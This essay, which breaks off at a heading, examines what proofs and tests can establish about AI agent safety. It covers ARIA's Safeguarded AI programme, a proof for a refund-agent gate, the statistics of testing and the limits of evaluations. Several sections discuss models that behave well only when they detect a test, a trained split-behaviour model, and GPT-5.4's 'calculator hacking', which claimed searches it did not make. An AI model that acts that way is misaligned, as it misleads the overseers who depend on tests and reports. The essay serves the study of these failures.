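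Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so a doubtful model gives a weaker guarantee. This helps with doubts the modellers have thought of, but it can't help with possibilities nobody considered. Duhem raised the same difficulty about crucial experiments.

They also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that sufficiently accurate models of the world must then be possible. This reply is weaker, because a safety proof has to cover every course that the system might take, while a dangerous system has to predict only one course of events and can correct its plan along the way.

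The best reply from advocates of these proofs is that every method of making AI safe, including threat modelling, relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. A proof also shows that the listed assumptions are enough to guarantee the goal, whereas an informal argument may depend on an assumption that nobody wrote down. But a proof is possible only if people can state the assumptions and the goal mathematically. They can do this for a cap on refunds, but not yet for a requirement that answers be harmless.

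Another defence compares AI with the rest of engineering, where people rely on layers of models. A chip designer works with ones and zeros. A model of the circuit justifies this, and a model of the materials justifies the circuit model. These models are good enough for most purposes, but an intelligent attacker may look for the places where they fail. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip, which is impossible in the designer's model. Defenders of proof conclude that engineers should extend their models to cover such effects. The example also supports the critics, because a proof based on the earlier model would not have revealed the attack.

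One participant in this debate suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from", and proposed that researchers measure progress by how far they can shrink the assumptions. This proposal restates the weak question about guarantees, and at least one defender of the approach welcomed it. It also gives an answer to Hatfield-Dodds, which is that moving the problem is worthwhile as long as the new assumptions are easier to check than the original claim.

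### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put these ideas into practice since mid-2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which began under David Dalrymple, has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

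The plan has since changed. In late 2025, ARIA stopped a competition to choose a team that would develop the machine-learning side. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that it would probably have selected nobody, because he now expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon without special funding. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann writes that £18 million has moved to tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. She now directs the programme, which aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will finish at the end of 2027.

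Dalrymple has become less hopeful about making advanced AI systems reliable. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes him as saying in January 2026 that the science needed to do this is unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He called controlling and limiting the harm the "next best thing".

The programme's current projects are closer to conventional verification than to a proof about society. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight projects, funded with £22 million, that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. These include work on code that runs on millions of Android devices and on software for containing AI agents. Ammann still describes the central toolkit, in which many AI agents would build models and proofs together, as future work for the programme.

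Work outside the programme gives some idea of what AI can already contribute. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relies on a report in *Ars Technica*, DeepMind used AI agents in a four-week project to prove important security properties of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. The system found no new faults in the parts it verified. It also correctly showed that the proof could not succeed for older versions with known faults, which is evidence that it does not simply approve whatever it receives. But the work covered only parts of the protocol and not the whole app, it built on earlier verification by Signal, and people gave input and reviewed the results at key stages.

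Security specialists also seem to want proofs of this narrower kind. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a ranking by experts from industry, government and civil society. The ninth of the ten most important priorities was proof that an AI system cannot take specific dangerous actions, such as sending out data without permission. The paper discloses that one author, who co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents, could benefit from this recommendation.

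Ammann expects that as AI finds more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The refund agent example shows why examining them can be difficult even when the proof takes only a few lines.

### A proof for the refund agent

Suppose the shop puts a small conventional program, the gate, between the language model and the payment service. For each order, let

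- p be the recorded price, which never changes;
- r be the total of the refunds recorded so far;
- s be the total that the payment service has sent to the customer.

Both r and s start at zero, and p is not negative. When the model asks for a refund of an amount a, the gate takes these steps, and it finishes one request before it starts the next:

1. If a is zero or negative, refuse.
2. If r + a is more than p, refuse.
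3. Otherwise, add a to r, and then instruct the payment service to send a.

The theorem is that s ≤ r ≤ p for every order after any number of requests, provided that the payment service sends each instruction at most once and in the stated amount. As in the earlier proof, r can't exceed p, because step 2 refuses any request that would take it higher. The new part is that s can't exceed r, because both start at zero and an accepted request raises r by a before the payment service can raise s by a.

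The proof depends on each step of the program. Without step 1, the model could ask for a refund of minus $100 on a $100 order. The gate would lower r to −100, and the payment service would presumably reject the negative payment. A request for $200 would then pass, because −100 + 200 is only 100. Testers might never think to try a negative refund, but anyone attempting the proof would discover the problem, because s = 0 and r = −100 would break s ≤ r.

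The order of the two actions in step 3 also matters. If the power fails after the gate records a refund but before it sends the instruction, the customer receives too little, which staff can correct. If the gate paid first and recorded the refund afterwards, a power failure in between could make it pay twice.

To draw conclusions about customers' money from this theorem, the owners must also assume that every refund passes through the gate and that the order records are correct. The first assumption is false if, for example, an employee can send refunds from the bank's website. Errors in the order records can be harder to notice.

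Suppose a customer buys a coat for $100, and a fault in the checkout system records the purchase twice, as orders 1041 and 1042. The customer returns the coat, and the agent refunds $100 on each order. The gate correctly allows both refunds, because the total refunded on each order doesn't exceed its recorded price. The theorem holds for both orders, even though the customer has received $200 for a $100 coat.

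An auditor could easily miss that a $100 payment on the bank statement matches both order 1041 and order 1042, because each record looks right when checked separately. The assumption that every order has its own payment is false, and the phrase "the recorded price is what the customer paid" doesn't make that assumption clear.

The owners could change the gate so that it adds up refunds for each payment instead of each order. A second order number for the same payment would then do no harm, and the same proof would work with "payment" in place of "order". The proof would still assume that each payment has a single correct reference number, but this is probably easier to check, because the shop can compare its records with the bank's own list of payments.

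The proof's most valuable feature is that it needs no assumptions about how the language model behaves. The model appears in it only as a source of requests, and the theorem covers every possible sequence of them. The theorem therefore holds even if the supplier replaces the model, a customer tricks it, or it behaves well only when it detects a test. The owners also don't have to predict the distribution of inputs in deployment.

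The proof also limits refund losses if the model is completely out of control, because the most the agent can do is refund every order in full. A shop with 2,000 correctly recorded orders at an average of $50 can lose at most $100,000 in refunds, which its owners can compare with their insurance coverage. The theorem doesn't prevent the agent from refunding customers who kept the goods, refusing refunds to customers who deserve them, or lying about the shop's policy.

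The independence from the model is easy to lose by accident. Suppose the owners later give the agent a tool for creating orders, so that it can arrange exchanges. The agent could then enter one purchase under two order numbers, and the accuracy of the records would depend on how the model behaves. The owners would have to remove the tool or put a second gate in front of it. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a more general result of this kind for software that carries out an agent's actions, but the result does not cover effects that bypass the software's interface, faults in the underlying software and hardware, or properties of content such as truthfulness.

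The owners can find evidence for the remaining premises by looking up who has permission to send payments and by comparing a sample of orders with the bank's records, although a sample may miss a duplicate.

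## What a finite number of tests establishes

If the shop's owners compare only a sample of orders with the bank's records, they may miss a duplicate among the rest. For some small programs, however, testers can try every case.

### Testing every case

For a single $100 order with requests in whole dollars, the gate's behavior depends on the total refunded so far, which should be between 0 and 100, and the amount of the new request. If the gate accepts only amounts from −1,000 to 1,000 as input, there are 101 × 2,001 = 202,101 combinations, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. If the new total is between 0 and 100 in every case, and the gate never sends more than it adds to the total, then no sequence of requests, however long, can make it send more than $100 altogether, because the total starts at zero.

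This is a deductive guarantee obtained by testing. It requires the gate to be deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing when given the same two numbers. The program in use must also be the one the testers ran.

Nobody can test a language model in this way. There are far too many possible messages, and most models choose their words partly at random, so one good reply to a message doesn't show that the next reply to it will be good. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, came closer than most by choosing a very small set of inputs. They varied the names and numbers in nine school arithmetic problems to make about 100,000 versions of each, then collected 16 to 40 answers to each version from three small models.

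Even this testing doesn't prove that a model will always solve a given version, but it did show where the failures were. In a problem about juggling balls, 82 per cent of one model's failures came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. A tester who left out that fraction would have missed most of them.

Testing also gives a deductive result when it finds a failure, because one real overpayment refutes the claim that the agent never overpays.

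### Checking every case up to a bound

Many programs have too many states to try one by one, but an analyst can still check every run up to a certain length. In 1999, Armin Biere and colleagues introduced a way of doing this called bounded model checking. The analyst writes logical formulas for the possible starting states, I, for the steps the program can take, T, and for the bad states, B. A solver then looks for states s₀ to sₖ that satisfy

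I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ)),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Any solution is a run that reaches a bad state within k steps. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the analyst has a deductive guarantee for all runs of up to k steps, but not for longer ones.

The choice of k matters even for the gate. If the gate did not check for negative amounts, making the shop overpay on a $100 order would take two requests, the first for minus $100 and the second for $200. A search would therefore miss this fault with k = 1 but find it with k = 2.

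To draw conclusions about longer runs, engineers often rely on the "small scope hypothesis", a term from Daniel Jackson, who led the development of the modelling tool Alloy. The hypothesis is that most faults in a design show up in some small example, so checking all the small examples will find most of the faults. This is an inductive assumption based on experience with software designs, and it has exceptions. For example, suppose a gate stores only the last 100 refunds on each order. A customer could receive $50, then 100 refunds of one cent each. The gate's record would no longer include the $50, so it would allow another $99. The fault needs at least 102 refunds, so a check of every run up to 101 would miss it.

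Sometimes an analyst can do without the small scope hypothesis. If the program can reach all its states within k steps, longer runs reach no new ones. The analyst can also show that a single step from any permitted state leads to another permitted state, which is how the proof about the gate works. Neither method is practical for a language model in a long conversation, because every message adds to the text the model responds to. It would also be risky to assume that the hypothesis holds for such conversations, since the experience behind it comes from a different kind of system.

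### The 3/n bound

When testers can't cover every case, they can draw cases at random and estimate how often the system fails. Suppose that the agent fails each test with probability p and that the tests are independent. The chance of passing all n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e⁻ⁿᵖ.

If a system fails each independent test with probability p, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np). This bound falls to 0.05 when np reaches ln 20, or about 3, so a system with a failure rate of 3/n or more would pass every test at most 5 per cent of the time. After n clean tests, statisticians therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, which they call the rule of three. For 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1 per cent. One failure in the n tests raises it to about 4.7/n. If the developers then repair the fault, they have a new system and have to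 start counting again.

The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is. It is not the probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on how likely it was, before the tests, that the agent was safe.

A rate below the bound can still mean many failures. A shop that handles 100,000 refunds a year could make nearly 100 overpayments at a rate just under 0.1 per cent.

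### How much a clean benchmark should change anyone's mind

AI developers often test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a clean result should shift the odds between two possible harm rates. Kaur works at APIsec, a security company that may have a commercial interest in how people test AI systems, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

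Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the number in a widely used benchmark called AdvBench. To compare a harm rate of 0.1 per cent with one of 0.05 per cent, one divides the chance of a clean result at the first rate by its chance at the second:

(0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77.

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now lower the probability of the higher one only from 50 to about 44 per cent. Clean results are much more informative about common harms. If the two rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds on the higher rate.

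Both of these figures are correct. Two others are one prompt too low because Kaur rounds down, but this doesn't affect the argument. Reducing the odds tenfold at the 1 per cent rate takes 458 prompts, not 457. Keeping the chance of a clean result below 5 per cent at that rate takes 299, not 298.

Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" as the most that a single result can shift the odds for a given testing budget. A clean result on 100,000 independent prompts can't halve the odds of one harm rate against a rate half as large if the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging benchmarks for such rare harms and find other evidence.

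Kaur also concludes that, at a harm rate of 1 per cent, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer. But a model with that rate would give about five harmful answers, so both results are evidence for a lower rate. One harmful answer favours a rate of 0.5 per cent over 1 per cent by about 7 to 1, and a clean result favours it by about 14 to 1. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a clean result can outweigh evidence of danger. It also doesn't apply to a claim that the model never gives a harmful answer, which one harmful answer refutes.

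Testers learn more from each attempt if they are good at telling safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a team of attackers succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the team fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1 per cent rate. A team that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails, however high its success rate. To measure these rates, the team has to attack models already known to be safe or unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report such measurements.

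### When tests are not independent

The 3/n bound assumes that each test is an independent draw. Benchmark writers often start from a few templates and write many variants of each, and a model that handles one variant well will probably handle the others well. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. If the refund agent's 3,000 tests were 25 variants of each of 120 conversations, with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 880 independent tests, and the bound would rise from 0.1 to about 0.34 per cent. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate.

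Adaptive attacks cause a similar problem. If an expert tries 100 prompts and bases each one on the last reply, the prompts are not independent and together count as one long test.

Published results don't always make clear what the developers counted. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of the prompts. Kaur points out that readers can't tell from this how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which matters because users receive individual responses.

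An agent's earlier tasks may also affect its later ones. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability for tasks that don't affect each other, and leaves out agents whose tasks are linked through memory or tools. If the refund agent stores notes about earlier customers, its 3,000th conversation may go differently from its first, even if the customer writes the same words.

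Doubt about whether tests are statistically independent can greatly weaken the conclusions drawn from them. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) include this doubt in an example calculation for the safety-protection system of a nuclear power plant. They find that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with a high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests.

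### Software that must almost never fail

In 1993, two papers examined whether testing could show that life-critical software meets its reliability targets. One, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considered targets such as one failure in a billion hours of flight. By the 3/n bound, demonstrating that rate would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need more than three centuries.

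Running several separately written versions of a program and letting them vote may not avoid this problem. If the versions failed independently, their failure rates could be multiplied to give a tiny number, but Butler and Finelli argued that showing independence at this level would itself take an impractical amount of testing.

The other paper, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, used Bayesian reasoning. Suppose that every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing. After n clean tests, the chance that the next m uses will also be clean is

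(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this probability is about one half, so a long clean record gives only an even chance of another equally long one. For the refund agent, 3,000 clean tests would give about a 3 per cent chance of 100,000 refunds without an overpayment. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining testing with other kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to support the most extreme targets.

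Aircraft nevertheless carry software that has to meet such targets. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, explains how this can be reasonable, using a model by Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo. Let c be the probability that the software has no faults at all, and q the probability that it fails on each use if it has some. The chance of n uses without a failure is

c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ.

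The first term doesn't shrink as n grows. If good design, careful review and proof justify setting c at 0.9, the software has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing over the life of an aircraft type, which Rushby puts at 100 million to a billion flights. Flying without failures increases this confidence. If the first tenth of those flights pass without a failure, the chance that the rest will too is at least about 93 per cent, whatever q is. Aircraft build up this experience gradually, through test flights and then regular service.

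A language model doesn't fit this framework well, because c has to come from something other than testing. A model that picks its words at random usually gives almost any text, including harmful text, at least a tiny probability, so it would be hard to argue that it has no faults at all. The gate is a much better candidate, because its proof can justify a high value of c.

### Extrapolating from small test sets

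Clean tests reveal little about rare failures, so researchers have looked for measurements that show more than a pass or a fail, such as asking the same question many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave only its single most predictable answer to each. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

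An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes matter at this scale. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 per cent of the requests. This judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9 per cent of the requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, so it probably wrongly flagged fewer than one safe answer in 10,000, at least on Olmo's answers.

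Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's. For example, if the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give some answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an answer. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

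Kim and colleagues apply the same idea to questions instead of answers. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10 per cent takes about 10 million ordinary samples. They concentrated on the versions of a problem that tend to cause failures, which reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of up to 156.

These methods measure a rate under known conditions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how a model will behave on many more questions than they tested. For each tested question, they measure the probability that the model misbehaves, however small. They fit a straight line to the ten highest probabilities on a suitable logarithmic scale, then extend it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of questions. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for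 floods and other rare extremes.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, checked these forecasts against larger sets of questions. When they used 900 questions about dangerous substances to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous direction. The largest sets were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test sets, whereas popular models receive billions of questions.

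In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took the beginnings of conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. After the release, they counted again in the new model's real conversations. Over three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

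The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix. But for this model, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The forecasts beat that assumption mainly on the rates that changed.

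The method also can't find a failure that never comes up in the sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

Any such estimate depends on where the prompts come from. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate random strings of word-pieces and search for ones that make a model write far too much or repeat itself. They reach rare behaviour in stages. If one in ten prompts passes a first level of severity, one in ten of those passes a second, and one in ten of those passes a third, then a prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the third. This can take as few as 200 queries. But people don't type such strings, and Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities are for comparing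 models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### From the tested rate to the rate in use

A simple calculation shows how much a different mix of inputs can matter. Divide requests into kinds. Let tₖ be the share of kind k in the tests, dₖ its share in deployment, and fₖ the agent's failure rate on that kind. The failure rate in the tests is the sum of tₖfₖ over all kinds, and the rate in use is the sum of dₖfₖ. If no kind is more than w times as common in use as in testing, then dₖ ≤ wtₖ for every k, so

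Σ dₖfₖ ≤ w Σ tₖfₖ.

The failure rate in use is therefore at most w times the tested rate. For the refund agent, 3,000 tests without a failure bound the tested rate at 0.1 per cent. With w = 50, the bound on the rate in use is 5 per cent.

The rate in use can really be this high. Suppose the test writers rarely thought of customers who ask for a second part-refund on the same order:

| Kind of request | Share of tests | Share in use | Ratio |
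|---|---|---|---|
| Second part-refund | 0.1% | 5% | 50 |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 95% | 0.95 |

An agent might overpay whenever a request involves a second part-refund, and never otherwise. If each test has a 0.1 per cent chance of involving one, the agent has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000. In use, second part-refunds make up one request in 20, and the agent overpays on all of them.

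For kinds of request that the tests can never include, no value of w is large enough, and the tests give no bound. Kaur makes the same point with an extreme case, in which all the failures are of a kind that almost never appears in the tests but makes up nearly all of the deployment. If the owners know that untested kinds make up at most 2 per cent of real requests, they can add this to the 5 per cent for the tested kinds and get a bound of 7 per cent. But the 2 per cent figure would have to come from somewhere other than the tests.

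The same is true of w. The tests show how common each kind of request was during testing, but w also depends on what customers will do. It can therefore differ between two shops that run the same 3,000 tests and get the same results. If second part-refunds make up 0.1 per cent of real requests at one shop and 50 per cent at the other, w is 1 at the first and 500 at the second.

In importance sampling, researchers know the equivalent ratio because they choose or can calculate both distributions. A shop has to estimate it from records of past requests, and future requests may differ. The estimate is especially unreliable if the agent has a fault that customers can profit from, because whoever discovers the fault will use it again and tell others, which increases w.

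Choosing the kinds is also difficult. The calculation assumes that the agent fails equally often on a given kind of request in testing and in use, which is false if, for example, the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Broad kinds such as "refund request" make w small, but they can hide a change in what customers ask within each kind. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so even two wordings of the same request may need to count as different kinds. But the narrower the kinds, the more likely some never appear in the tests.

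The owners don't need to know w if they test each kind of request separately. Suppose they divide all requests into ten kinds and run 3,000 tests of each without a failure. Because any of the ten bounds could be wrong, each must be loosened from 3/n to 5.3/n for all ten to hold together with 95 per cent confidence. This bounds the failure rate for each kind at 0.18 per cent. The overall failure rate is a weighted average of the ten rates, so it is also below 0.18 per cent, whatever mix of requests customers send. This method requires ten times as many tests, and it assumes that the ten kinds cover every request and that the tests of each kind are typical of the real requests of that kind.

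In practice, a change in the mix of requests may increase forecasting error much less than it could in the worst case. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with these older conversations, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. This is encouraging for ordinary conversation, but the result averages over kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI already tracked. It doesn't show how far the rate could rise for a new kind of misbehaviour, or when attackers choose the requests.

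### Lower and upper bounds on capability

Capability tests have the same asymmetry as a search for counterexamples. A model that breaks into a computer during a properly recorded test can certainly do so under those conditions, but a model that fails might still succeed with better instructions or tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds.

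They give an example from computer security. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and software around a model that help it work through a task. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt, and all of them when it had several attempts.

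More tests of the original kind would not have revealed this. They would only have given a more precise estimate of the success rate with the original scaffolding. The 3/n bound likewise applies only to the conditions tested. To get an upper bound on the capability itself, testers would have to cover every prompt, tool and method of further training that anyone might use.

Barnett and Thiergart are again more hopeful about testing for misuse by people, because testers then need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do. Testers may manage this if they have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further on dangerous tasks. But testers lose these advantages if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, and even with them, testers may not be able to match experts working for a government. Barnett and Thiergart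 think current evaluations are extremely likely to miss something important.

Failing to find a capability doesn't prove that it is absent, but it can be fairly strong evidence, so the claim that it is not strong evidence is too sweeping. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the same testers find the capability in models known to have it, which Kaur recommends measuring. If they succeed with nine in ten such models and rarely report a capability that isn't there, their failure with a new model is fairly strong evidence, provided the new model is similar to the ones they practised on. This condition is hardest to meet for a model more capable than any before it.

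## Experiments on whether test behaviour predicts behaviour in use

The w bound assumes that a system fails equally often on a given kind of request in testing and in use. Researchers can check this by sending a model the same requests under two sets of conditions and comparing the answers.

### One model, two interfaces

Most benchmark results come from an application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts to a model. Most people instead use a chat website, which may add hidden instructions and moderation. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared the two for GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people using ChatGPT without logging in. They used 401 multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench (safety). They asked each question three times in each of four conditions,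 collecting 4,812 responses within a week. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Benchmark | API, no search | Website, no search | API, web search | Website, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SafetyBench, the API was more accurate than the website with search off but less accurate with search on. A tester who used only the API could overestimate or underestimate the website's accuracy, depending on the search setting. On BBQ, the gaps between the interfaces were small enough to be due to chance.

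Individual answers varied more than these averages suggest. Depending on the condition, between 6 and 21 per cent of questions got different answers on different runs. Randomness therefore explains some of the disagreement between the interfaces, but not all of it. On SafetyBench without search, two API answers to the same question disagreed 4.3 per cent of the time, two website answers 8.2 per cent, and an API answer and a website answer 10.3 per cent. With search on, the two interfaces shared only about 4 per cent of their cited web pages.

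The model refused only six times, and never in all three runs of a question under the same condition. Encarnación and colleagues conclude that a guardrail is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. Six refusals are weak evidence for this, but a tester who asks each question once could record a refusal that a user would get past by repeating the question.

The audit covers one model, and it can't show which part of the website caused the differences, because the researchers didn't vary the hidden instructions. A shop should test the agent through the interface its customers will use, with the same settings, and ask each question several times.

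### Why well-supported steps may not form a chain

People often reason in steps instead of testing the whole system in its setting. For example, they may reason that because a model did well on a benchmark, a product built on it will write good drafts, and that human reviewers will catch the remaining errors. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that the conclusion can have no evidence for it even when good evidence supports every step. He calls the underlying issue "projectibility", which is whether the evidence justifies extending a result from observed cases to a particular set of unobserved ones.

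His main example is software that drafts legal research memos. Suppose one study finds that a model correctly answers 90 per cent of questions about legal texts it is given, and another finds that lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches a legal database. Neither study measures how often the application fails to find the most important case. If that happens on 20 per cent of requests and the lawyers don't run their own search, a fifth of the finished memos are defective, even though both results are true.

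Real products have had a similar problem. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues, in which tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters "hallucinated", or made invented or false statements, on more than 17 per cent of queries. Vendors had advertised some of the evaluated tools as free of hallucinations.

A chain can also fail when both studies measure the same thing on the same cases. In a hypothetical example, system A has the higher benchmark score and writes defective drafts 10 per cent of the time, while system B does so 40 per cent of the time. Reviewers check an equal number of drafts from each and catch 90 per cent of the defects overall. Applying that average to both systems suggests that 1 per cent of A's finished memos and 4 per cent of B's will be defective. But A's defects might be missing cases, which are hard to notice, while B's are invented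 citations, which are easy to check. If reviewers catch half of A's defects and all of B's, the average is still 90 per cent, but 5 per cent of A's memos are defective and none of B's are. An accurate average can therefore lead to the wrong ranking of two systems.

The firm can avoid the chain by testing finished memos directly. Reynolds works through such a trial with made-up results. An Ontario employment-law group tests 200 requests of each of two types and will accept a defect rate of up to 3 per cent after review. For questions about whether a termination clause is enforceable, 38 drafts are defective before review and one afterwards. For questions about how much notice a dismissed employee should get, 52 are defective before review and 18 afterwards. At 95 per cent confidence, the defect rate after review is below 2.35 per cent for the first type and above 5.9 per cent for the second.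 The trial therefore supports using the software for the first type but not the second, although both are employment-law questions.

The trial doesn't confirm that the benchmark predicts performance on legal work. It tests one system with one score, so it can't show whether systems with higher scores produce fewer defects. But the firm no longer needs the benchmark for its decision.

### When the system responds to the test

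Testing under the conditions of use solves both of these problems, unless the system behaves differently because someone is testing it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, could cause this.

Suppose the refund agent overpays in 5 per cent of real conversations but never in one it classifies as a test. The owners can't expose this fault by adding kinds of request that the tests left out, because the agent handles any request correctly in a test. After 3 million clean tests, the 3/n bound is 0.0001 per cent. That bound holds in tests, but the agent still overpays in 5 per cent of real conversations. The w bound doesn't help either, because its assumption of equal failure rates is false.

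Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem as a theorem with three assumptions:

- the tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions;
- the system's behaviour can depend on signals that are correlated with being tested;
- two hypotheses about the system agree on everything the tester can observe and disagree elsewhere.

Each possible test result then has the same probability under both hypotheses, so no result is evidence for one over the other, however often the tester repeats the test.

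The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the theorem is less surprising than it sounds. Like Arvan's argument about infinitely many functions, it also does not show how probable the bad hypothesis is. Santos-Grueiro says that it is not a universal impossibility result and that behavioural tests remain informative. The second assumption explains why the problem can persist as a test suite grows, since every new test may carry the same signals. An undetectable backdoor also makes behaviour depend on a signal, but one that an attacker supplies rather than one that the testers supply by accident.

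He illustrates the theorem with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. The bridge across the lava always has guardrails in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky short cut when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first fails 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In use, the first fails 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.4 per cent. The test results are misleading, but a tester who removed some guardrails would have found the fault, so the example is closer to ordinary distribution shift than to a system that recognises every test.

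In the second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to give one harmless label when an explicit signal indicated a test and another when the signal indicated real use. On new prompts with the original signals, the model gave the intended label every time. A tester who observed only the test condition would have seen no sign of the other behaviour.

He then reworded the signals in 2,880 cases while keeping their meaning. The model gave the intended label in 15.9 per cent of cases. In two-thirds it gave neither label, and when it did give one, it was nearly always the label for tests, whatever the signal meant. So the model had learned to respond to particular wording and could not recognise tests in general. The experiment proves that a model can have this split behaviour, but not that models acquire it in ordinary training.

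### How well models can recognise a test

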